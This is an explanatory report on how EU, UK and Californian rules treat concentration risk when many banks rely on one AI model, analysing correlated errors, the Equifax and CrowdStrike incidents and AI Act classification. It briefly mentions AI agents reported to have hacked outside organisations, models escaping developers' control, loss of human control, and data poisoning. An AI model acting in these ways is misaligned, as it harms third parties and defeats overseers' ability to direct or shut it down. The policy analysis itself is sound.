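# How regulation treats the risk of many people and firms relying on the same AI model

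## Outages, misuse and correlated error: three risks of a widely used model

Banks, insurers and many other businesses now use artificial intelligence models they did not build for part of their work. A handful of companies train the largest of these, called foundation models because other firms build products on them. The developers sell access over the internet, either directly or through cloud companies that rent out computing power. This is convenient for each customer, but it leaves many customers dependent on the same few suppliers, a condition regulators call concentration.

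Some laws treat such wide use or dependence as a risk in its own right. The EU's AI Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts the most important technology suppliers to finance under direct oversight, and the UK has a similar regime. How much these rules can achieve depends on whether a model stops working, someone misuses it, or it keeps working but gives all its users the same wrong answer.

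### What the terms cover

In an outage, the model stops responding or slows so badly that users cannot get results. Misuse is deliberate harm, as when a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraud emails. In a correlated error, the service keeps running, but many users get the same wrong result because they share the model or its source.

Firms can share a flaw without buying the same product. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the committee that oversees the UK financial system as a whole said that if many firms build on the same open-source components or data libraries, and these contain an unnoticed error, the firms could all misjudge the same risks and so "misprice and misallocate credit". The committee compared this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a collective mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble. It covered supplier outages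 and cyberattacks under separate headings.

Market correlation means that firms act alike at the same time, for instance by selling together. Unlike correlated error, it can occur when every firm is right. Suppose 40 investment funds have borrowed money to buy the same bond, and each fund's model correctly forecasts that the price will fall. The funds all sell, which pushes the price down much further than the bad news alone would have, and those with the most debt then have to sell other assets as well. A more accurate model would not help, because the forecasts were already right. The Bank of England committee noted that individual institutions may not take account of their collective effect on the market. A correlated error, by contrast, can remain in loan books for a year without affecting market prices.

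Official lists of AI risks do not always give correlated error its own category. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, identified four main vulnerabilities: dependence on concentrated suppliers, market correlations, cyberattacks, and model risk together with data quality and governance. It placed common models that push lending and pricing in one direction under market correlations. It placed inaccurate outputs under model risk, which it described mainly as a problem for individual firms with weak governance. An inaccurate output shared by many firms therefore falls partly under each category.

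Participants in an October 2025 workshop in Canada came closer to identifying the problem. *FIFAI II*, from Canada's federal bank supervisor, OSFI, records their warning that language models trained on similar data make "correlated failures" more likely, so even separate models may make similar errors. But they raised this in a discussion of operational resilience, alongside the risk that one cloud company becomes a single point of failure.

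These risks can also overlap. An attacker who secretly corrupts a model's training data, a technique called data poisoning, could make the model wrong for every customer while it runs normally. The result would be a correlated error with a malicious cause, and a bank that received the wrong numbers would find them about as hard to notice as accidental errors.

### Why sharing matters, in numbers

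A shared model may make the system riskier even if it is no worse than the models it replaces. If 100 banks each have a 1% chance per year of a serious model error, the expected number of such errors is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year, whether the banks share one model or each has its own. But the more closely the banks' errors are linked, the more widely the actual number varies around that average.

Write n for the number of banks, p for each bank's chance of an error, and r for the correlation between any two banks' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always err together). Count a bank as 1 in a year when it errs and 0 otherwise. Each bank then contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of banks adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p). The variance of the total number of failures is therefore

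np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is its square root. For 100 banks and a 1% chance of error:

| Correlation r | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.97 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 3.28 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 7.07 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 9.95 |

Even a weak correlation has a large effect, because the formula multiplies it by 99. If errors are unrelated, the chance of ten or more failures in one year is about one in 13 million. If r = 1, there are 100 failures in one year out of a hundred and none in the other 99.

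Sharing a model also makes it harder to learn from experience. Banks with unrelated models would have about ten failures in a decade, and their supervisors could study each one. With a perfectly shared model, there is a 90% chance of no failures in that decade, so a clean record is weak evidence that the model is safe.

A shared model may fail less often, because a large developer can spend far more on testing than any single bank. Suppose sharing halves the yearly chance of an error to 0.5%. The expected number of failures also halves, but at r = 1 the standard deviation is still about 7. To match the standard deviation of 100 unrelated models, the shared model would have to fail about a hundred times less often than each of them, or roughly once in 10,000 years.

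How much the spread matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If 40 simultaneous failures did 40 times the damage of one, only the average number of failures would matter. In banking, the damage would probably be greater. When one lender misjudges its risks, its own capital absorbs the loss and its rivals can go on lending. The Bank of England committee was concerned that simultaneous losses at several important firms could tighten the supply of credit to the whole economy, or spread through a loss of confidence.

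The real value of r is hard to guess. Banks that use the same model still feed it different data, set different approval thresholds and give their staff different powers to overrule it, so r is below 1.

### The lending case

Suppose 40 of a country's 100 banks use the same AI model to estimate how likely loan applicants are to default. Each of the 40 reaches the model through one of three cloud companies, and no single cloud company serves them all.

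The developer updates the model without notifying the banks, and the product name and connection stay the same. The estimates are as good as before for most borrowers, but the new version understates the risk of default for one class of them. Suppose 4% of these borrowers will default and the model now estimates 2%. If a bank loses half of the loan whenever a borrower defaults, it has to charge about 2% of the amount lent to cover its expected losses, but it now charges 1%. Because these borrowers look safer than they are, the 40 banks also approve more of them.

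All 40 banks eventually lose money on the new loans, which look healthy at first because few borrowers default in their first months. The losses occur even though the model answers every request on time through all three cloud companies, nobody has attacked it, and no bank has used it for anything improper.

If the 40 banks that share a model always err together and the other 60 err independently, the average correlation across all pairs of banks is about 0.16. The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 4, four times the figure for unrelated models, even though most of the banks do not use the shared model.

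Something close to this invented case has happened without AI. On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the large American credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some scoring models then used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025). Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. It sold the resulting scores until 8 April. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Some of the underlying data that Equifax sold was also wrong, so scores that other companies calculated from it may have been off too.

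For those three weeks lenders kept receiving scores, so no outage alerted them to the error. By the summer of 2022 Equifax had told lenders and insurers that scores might have been too low, and it offered to reimburse lenders for interest rate adjustments, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. In August 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement over the error, which may have affected about 4 million consumers (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

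The error in the lending case is harder to catch than the Equifax error, for two reasons. First, the Equifax mistakes that the Bureau counted made borrowers look worse than they were. People who are refused a loan or charged too much for one have a reason to complain, but people who are charged too little do not. Second, Equifax could recalculate the scores with the correct date and see who had lost points, whereas a lender cannot check an estimate of future default until enough loans have been repaid or defaulted.

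### CrowdStrike: a shared defect that became an outage

CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024 is a hard case for these definitions. The company sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and checks for signs of attack. It regularly sends customers' machines small files of pattern-matching rules that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. These files are separate from the AI models in the same product.

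On 19 July one of these files crashed the machines that received it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the definition for one type of rule, which listed 21 inputs, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so testing and several live releases did not reveal the mismatch. The new file was the first to check that field for a specific value. CrowdStrike's validation program passed the file because it was designed on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be supplied. On customers' machines, the software tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its data in memory, and crashed Windows.

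Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large despite this small share, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. According to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, a report by two Canadian regulators uses the outage as a case study in dependence on suppliers, with losses of about $5.4 billion.

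The CrowdStrike incident resembles a correlated error in its cause, because one defect in one supplier's product hit many customers in the same way at the same time. But the definitions classify incidents by effect, and the machines stopped, so it counts as an outage. The Bank of England committee also cited it as an example of operational disruption. Classifying by effect is useful in practice because everyone can see when a crash happens and when it is over. CrowdStrike measured its recovery by the number of its Windows sensors online, which had returned to about 99% of the earlier level by 29 July. The same measure would have stayed at 100% throughout the lending case, so it would not have revealed the error.

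Such a file could have caused a correlated error rather than an outage if a slightly different fault had made the software flag harmless activity as an attack, or miss a real attack, on millions of machines that otherwise ran normally. CrowdStrike listed "false-positive detection volume spikes" alongside system crashes among the problems that a staged release can contain.

Among other changes after the incident, the company now releases new files in stages, starting with a small group of machines and gathering data before each wider release. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files. Staging would help against a correlated error too, but only if the fault appears during the pause between stages. A crash is obvious at once, but an underestimate of default risk might take a year to show.

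### How many firms depend on the same models

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 628 organisations (352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 financial regulators) between October 2025 and January 2026. Across all three groups, 69% of respondents used OpenAI's models, 47% Google's and 32% Anthropic's. Among financial firms alone, the shares were 76%, 57% and 35%. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, added that five providers account for over 80% of the foundation models that respondents use.

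The cloud services that AI models run on are also concentrated among a few providers. Of the financial firms, 46% used Amazon's cloud, 29% used Microsoft's and 24% used Google's. Together, the three served more than 80% of the industry respondents.

These figures show how widely firms use a supplier's models better than they show how much firms depend on them. A bank that drafts emails with an OpenAI model counts the same as one that could not process a loan without it. Respondents could name several providers, and those that named OpenAI may use different models or versions. The survey therefore gives little idea of how easily a firm could replace one model with another. Participation was voluntary, the answers were self-reported, and smaller institutions make up a relatively large part of the sample.

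The figures also don't show that the lending case exists today. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, but AI here includes older machine learning methods as well as foundation models. In April 2025 the Bank of England committee said AI use in credit risk management was still in its infancy overall, with some firms using established techniques such as decision trees. The concentration is real and AI is moving into credit decisions, but neither source gives the number of banks that rely on the same model to judge borrowers.

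Among regulators, 43% named concentration as a concern, compared with 28% of financial firms. When explaining why shared exposure to a few providers could become systemic, though, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance wrote of "disruptions", which suggests an outage more than a wrong answer.

### Four questions for every rule

Whether a rule would be of any use in the lending case comes down to four questions.

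1. Does its trigger pick out shared models? Every rule needs a test for what it covers, such as a model's computing power, its number of users or the importance of its customers. A test that counts members of the public could miss a model that only 40 banks use. One that looks at the banks' direct suppliers could stop at the three cloud companies and never get to the developer.

2. Does it make anyone look for shared errors? A bank that checks its own results sees one loan book. To find the fault in the lending case, someone would have to compare default estimates across many banks, or run the old and new versions of the model on the same borrowers.

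3. Does it make anyone report them? A duty to report "incidents" may begin only when a service fails or an attacker gets in. Without a wider duty, a bank that discovered the fault could correct its own loans and leave the other 39 to find out for themselves. Reporting also attracts little enthusiasm. When OSFI and its partners asked workshop participants which measures would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks, 52% chose legislation on AI service providers and 4% chose mandatory incident reporting, although each person could pick two options.

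4. Does its remedy work when the service is running but wrong? Backup systems and recovery deadlines are ways to restore a service that has stopped. In the lending case the developer would have to withdraw or correct the update, and each bank would have to work out which loans it had priced with the faulty version.

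## How the EU AI Act decides that a model poses systemic risk

A model can enter the AI Act's systemic-risk tier because it is among the most capable in the world, or because the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it belongs there. The number of firms using the model matters only to the Commission's decision, and it is unclear whether that number alone could be enough.

A model must also be general-purpose. Under Article 3(63), this means it must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into many other products. If the 40 banks in the lending case share a model that can only score borrowers, that model is not general-purpose and stays outside the systemic-risk tier however many banks use it. The rest of this section therefore assumes that the banks use a general-purpose model to estimate default risk.

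Another part of the Act covers credit scoring, whatever kind of model performs it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring that can deny people a loan among the "high-risk" uses of AI. The rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But that category depends on what a system is for, so a scoring tool falls into it whether one bank uses it or 40 do.

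### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52* page, sets three conditions for systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model to the products and firms that depend on it. Under Article 3(64), reproduced on the Institute's *Recital 111* page, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models.

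Most of the Act's definition of systemic risk fits a correlated error quite well. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the harm need not come from an attack or an outage. An error that passes from one developer to 40 banks spreads along the value chain, and large enough losses would have a significant impact on the market.

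Underestimating default risk is hard to describe as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, because a much weaker model or even a spreadsheet can do it too. One could argue that the risk still results from the model's capabilities, since banks hand lending decisions to a model only because it is so capable. That is a reasonable account of how the danger arises, but it requires a very broad reading of "specific".

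### Two routes into the tier

Article 51(1) of the Act gives two ways to classify a model as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Under point (a), a model is classified this way if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Under point (b), the Commission can classify a model by decision if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the classification rule in Article 51.

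Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on decimal numbers. The total includes the main training run, the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning before release.

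A common rule of thumb for language models gives a sense of the scale. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens the figure would be 1.2 × 10^25, just over it.

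This calculation does not depend on how many customers a model has. A model above the threshold qualifies before anyone has used it, and gaining users does not make a model more capable. If the 40 banks use one of the largest general-purpose models, it probably qualifies already. If they use a smaller, cheaper model that estimates default risk just as well, it may not qualify, even though the banks depend on it just as much. The faulty update affects the calculation only if it involves extra training, which adds a little to the total.

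Under Article 52, a developer whose model meets point (a) must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer should have reported but did not.

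If the Commission has designated a model under the Annex XIII criteria, its developer can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision and only with new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of all models classified as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### What Annex XIII counts

Annex XIII has seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out in full. Five describe the model itself:

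- its number of parameters
- the quality or size of its training data
- the computing power used to train it, or a proxy such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results in tests of capability, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use

The remaining two criteria concern the model's reach. The first is whether that reach gives the model a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

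The figure of 10,000 looks like a counterpart to the computing threshold, but it has a much weaker effect.

| | Training compute | Business users |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | At least 10,000, registered and established in the EU |
| What the Act presumes | High-impact capabilities | High impact on the internal market |
| Duty to notify the Commission | Yes, within two weeks | None under Article 52 |
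| Result | The model is in the tier unless the developer shows it poses no systemic risk | The Commission may weigh this with the other criteria |

Article 52 does not require a developer to notify the Commission when it signs up its ten-thousandth business customer, so the Commission would have to find out in some other way.

Annex XIII also does not make clear whom to count. The presumption is based on the number of users to whom the model has been "made available", some of whom may not rely on it. If a large cloud company adds a model to its catalogue, the model could be considered available to every business with an account there, including those that never try it. On that reading, many models would pass 10,000 almost at once. Under a narrower reading, only businesses that have signed up for the model itself would count.

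For the lending case, the bigger problem is that the criterion counts every business equally. Forty banks that make half the loans in a country count the same as forty cafés that use the model to write menus, and they are only 0.4% of the 10,000 businesses needed for the presumption. Annex XIII has no criterion for a model's share of an industry, the importance of the decisions it supports, or how easily customers could replace it. A general-purpose model good enough for 40 banks to adopt probably has thousands of other business customers, so it might reach the threshold anyway, but almost entirely because of those other customers.

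### Can reach alone qualify a model?

Suppose 200,000 European businesses use a model that is much less capable than the best ones and took only 10^24 operations to train. Its developer does not have to notify the Commission. Could the Commission still place the model in the systemic-risk tier because so many firms use it?

Article 51(1)(b) arguably allows a model without top capabilities to be classified as posing systemic risk, because it refers to "capabilities or an impact". If a model always needed top capabilities, the words "or an impact" would seem redundant. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose, support this reading. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Recital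 110 adds that systemic risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach". The power to designate models also exists to complement the computing threshold, and it would do so poorly if it could cover only the same kind of model.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) draws on these passages to argue that the Act permits the Commission to take reach into account. It proposes reach as one criterion among others, so it supports only part of the argument made here.

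The argument that reach alone cannot create systemic risk relies on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities and mentions reach only to describe how such a risk comes to affect the market. A recital cannot change that definition, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. Recital 111 also gives the other side less support than it first appears to, because the sentence that mentions reach opens with the words "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". Recital 110 is compatible with this view as well, because a risk that grows with reach can still require a dangerous capability to arise.

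On this reading, the 10,000-user presumption still matters, even if reach is never enough by itself. A developer might use an efficient training method to build a model close to the frontier with fewer than 10^25 operations, and wide use could then be the deciding factor in designating it.

Article 51 refers to an impact equivalent to "those set out in point (a)", but point (a) mentions only capabilities. The European Commission fills this gap in its published answers on general-purpose models, where it describes its power to designate models as a way to capture those "with an impact equivalent to the most advanced models". It lists the number of users among the relevant criteria. A model's impact is therefore compared with that of a frontier model, but the Commission does not say whether a large number of users alone could make the two equivalent.

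The Commission could probably designate a widely used model that is somewhat behind the frontier if it relied on reach together with other criteria, since Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. A decision based only on user numbers would be much easier to challenge in court, because the Commission would have to identify a risk specific to high-impact capabilities in a model that lacks them. Such a decision might also achieve little, because the extra duties concern systemic risks as Article 3(65) defines them, and a model designated for its reach might have few such risks for its developer to address.

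California avoided this dispute by not considering a model's reach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU figure. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Successful developers tend to have more users, but the law does not count users, and no authority can add a model because many firms depend on it. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful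 human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The list does not include honest mistakes about borrowers, even if they cost banks several billion dollars.

### A proposal for measuring reach

To use reach, the Commission would need a way to measure it. Röttger and colleagues designed one for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which had assembled a pool of 15 outside experts to advise on this part of the Act. The Centre's editors state that the study's recommendations do not represent the Commission's position, and the study leaves open whether the Act allows the reporting it proposes.

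The study defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose software sends requests to the model. It excludes people who only read an AI-written article or receive an automated decision based on AI analysis. Röttger and colleagues leave out indirect exposure because nearly every internet user would otherwise fall within the reach of the major models, and the measure could no longer be used to distinguish between them.

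They propose counting users in three ways, depending on how people get to the model:

- For an app or website with accounts, count the registered users who send more than N requests to the model in a given period.
- For one without accounts, count internet addresses instead, which is slightly less accurate because one person can use several.
- For an API, the connection through which other software calls the model, count the account holders who make more than N requests.

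The study suggests a period of one month and an N somewhat above 1, so that the count includes casual users but not people who try a model only once.

The API count can miss many users, since one account may belong to a company whose app serves a hundred thousand people. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose making that company report its users too. This counts some people twice, such as those who use the same model through two different services, but they expect the effect on the totals to be negligible. They reject public signs of popularity, such as downloads and search traffic, because these are poor measures of how many people use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

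Each month, every company that offers access to general-purpose models and has enough users would send the authority a file with its user numbers for each model. These companies would include cloud companies that offer other developers' models. The authority would then add up the figures for each model across all companies.

There would be two thresholds. A reporting threshold would determine which companies have to send figures. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands of users, which they think would cover hundreds of companies. A "trigger" threshold would apply to a model's total users across all companies and determine when its reach becomes a relevant factor. They suggest this might be in the millions. They do not fix either number because there is very little public information on how many people in the EU use each model. They suggest starting the reporting several months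 before choosing the thresholds.

The study is mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot influences what its users read and how topics are presented to them, so a small slant repeated across millions of conversations could shift what a society believes. The study's examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, one that favours American cultural norms, and one that misinforms people about climate change. These problems don't require a frontier model, and they can all occur in ordinary use without malicious intent.

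This comes close to correlated error, but the harm in the study comes from many small effects on individual beliefs that gradually add up. In the lending case there are only 40 users, and the harm comes from large financial losses they suffer together.

Röttger and colleagues write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so they expect its risks to be less severe than those of dangerous capabilities, though they think risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". This judgement seems fair for slanted chatbot answers, but it does not carry over to banking, because they exclude models used in critical settings and give financial systems as an example. They accept that such use may pose systemic risk, and describe it as another possible meaning of reach, one that depends on where people use a model rather than how many use it.

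The study also acknowledges drawbacks to using reach as a criterion. The rules would cover developers of weaker models, which could distract from the risks of the most capable ones. An emphasis on bias would make the rules more contentious in places that see bias as a political matter, and the authority would need staff who understand social effects as well as technical safety. The study does not assess whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

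### The lending case under this measure

Suppose each of the 40 banks connects its loan software to the model through one cloud account. Under the study's measure, the model gains 40 users. Even if the banks together use it to assess a million applicants a year, the applicants don't count as users, because they never interact with the model themselves.

Counting bank staff would change little. If 50 loan officers at each of the 40 banks typed questions into an internal tool, the total would be 2,000 people, still far below a trigger in the millions. Each bank would count as a provider in the study's sense, since it makes the model available to its staff, but its 50 users would fall below a reporting threshold in the thousands. The authority would therefore probably still see only the 40 cloud accounts.

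Because the authority adds up each model's figures across companies, it would combine all three cloud companies' reports and see that their customers depend on the same developer. Röttger and colleagues also want figures for exact model versions, so if the cloud companies knew about the update, the reports could show how many accounts had moved to the new version and when. The reports would not show that these accounts belonged to banks or that the banks used the model for lending, because Röttger and colleagues assume that nothing is known about the content of users' requests.

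### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Commission had designated any model as posing systemic risk because of its reach. It has designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold based on user numbers (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But that decision covers ChatGPT as an online search engine and does not place the models behind it in the AI Act's systemic-risk tier.

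The Commission could clarify the role of reach without designating a model. It can amend the computing threshold and the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that lets it adjust parts of a law. It does not appear to have used this power for either purpose, and the threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported in February that an internal document had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) noted that the criteria might still be adopted that year, and listed a review of the computing threshold among the priorities.

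The Commission has made more progress on enforcement. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. A regulation on how it evaluates models and conducts cases that may lead to fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. In the first enforcement test, which had little to do with a model's reach, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

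Reach could become more important if the Commission raises the computing threshold. France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the existing threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would let some older and smaller models drop out of the systemic-risk tier. Many firms may choose these models because they are cheap and good enough, and the Commission would then have to decide whether their wide use is a reason to keep them in the tier.

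## What the EU AI Act requires once a model is in the systemic-risk tier

Article 55 of the AI Act places four extra duties on the developer of a model in the systemic-risk tier: it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Whether these duties cover an error shared by the many people and firms relying on the model depends largely on whether the developer counts such errors as a systemic risk.

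RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from developing, selling or using the model, so this duty isn't limited to attacks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. They must also secure the model, which could stop an intruder from corrupting it but doesn't address a developer's honest mistakes.

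### From duties to procedure

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for all four duties. The experts describe the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu as voluntary, but under *Article 55*, developers that neither follow an approved code nor comply with a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

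Before a model goes on sale, a developer that has signed the Code must go through four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Analyse each one, by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set out in advance and a safety margin.
4. If they are not, reduce them and start again. Where necessary, the developer must also hold the model back, withdraw it or recall it.

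The developer records all this in a Model Report for the AI Office.

In the lending case, an update to a model already on sale introduces the fault. Under the Code, a developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. Examples include a material change in the model's behaviour or in how customers use it. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing that change. That would be the best time to catch the fault, because no bank has yet made a loan with the new version. But the developer doesn't know that the new version's loan-default estimates are worse, and it may never have mentioned lending in its case for calling the risks acceptable.

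The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This makes sense for biological weapons, because a less capable model is less dangerous, but little sense for estimates of default, where the danger is that the model becomes less accurate. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown, but it can meet that condition when the model has a fault nobody has noticed.

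After release, developers must monitor the model's behaviour and effects. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as collecting user feedback, talking regularly with affected groups, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. A developer could use these methods to ask banks how the model's estimates compare with actual defaults, but the Code does not specifically require this.

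### Which risks a developer has to look for

Every developer that signs the chapter must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model helps to cause
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes possible
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do

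The lending case fits none of these. Harmful manipulation can target "high-stakes decision-makers", which might include a bank's loan committee, but the manipulation has to be strategic, and an unintended wrong estimate is not.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must draw on examples that include risks to economic security and critical sectors, so mispriced loans at 40 banks could easily go on the list. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

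The Code divides the characteristics that describe a risk's nature into "essential" and "contributing" ones. The lending case has several contributing characteristics. The risk grows with the model's reach, it could set off a chain reaction if many banks cut their lending, and banks cannot easily undo loans they have already made. The case also has "asymmetric impact", where a small number of events causes disproportionate harm, as when one update affects 40 banks. It lacks speed, another contributing characteristic, because the losses build up slowly.

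The essential characteristics come from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. As with the classification of models, a mistake that a much weaker model could also make may not meet this requirement, no matter how many contributing characteristics it has.

The Code's list of possible sources of risk comes closer to correlated error. It includes a tendency to "hallucinate" (to present false information as fact), discriminatory bias, and "lack of performance reliability". It also includes the number of business users and end-users, counting people who use a product built on the model. Loan officers at the 40 banks would count, although applicants who never use the software probably would not. But a source only helps to explain how a risk might arise. An unreliable model with millions of users poses a systemic risk under the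 Code only if the resulting risk also has the essential characteristics.

### Do the duties fit risks that come from wide use?

Röttger and colleagues, who proposed a way to measure reach in a study for the Joint Research Centre, also asked whether the extra duties would address the risks that reach creates. They had only the third draft of the Code, so their findings need checking against the final text.

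| Finding about the third draft | Final text | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The four risks singled out all come from frontier capabilities, not reach | Four risks remain compulsory, and none depends mainly on reach | Yes |
| Risks to democracy and non-discrimination are secondary considerations | Developers "will draw upon" both as examples when listing possible risks | Partly, as the wording is firmer |
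| Bias is a possible source of risk | Bias, hallucination and unreliability are all possible sources | Yes |
| User numbers are a possible source of risk | They remain one, in almost the same words | Yes |
| Protection of the model's parameters is mainly relevant to capability risks | A model is exempt if a more capable one is free to download | Yes |
| The duties make little specific mention of reach | Reach is a contributing characteristic, and assessments must include widely used versions | Mostly |
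| Most duties are general enough to cover risks from reach | Most duties apply to whichever systemic risks the developer identifies | Only if the developer identifies such risks |

Röttger and colleagues concluded that the duties seem compatible with risks that arise from a model's reach. For example, a Model Report could include tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. The final Code still allows this, but it requires such tests only if the developer has identified bias as a systemic risk.

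Still, there is a good argument that the duties are already broad enough to cover correlated error. Article 55 covers risks from the ordinary use of a model. The Code's opening principles call for an interpretation that serves its purpose, and for developers to consider how quickly adoption is growing when they identify risks. If capability levels are unsuitable for a risk outside the compulsory four, a developer can use acceptance criteria that don't depend on capability, such as a limit on how far default estimates may shift between versions.

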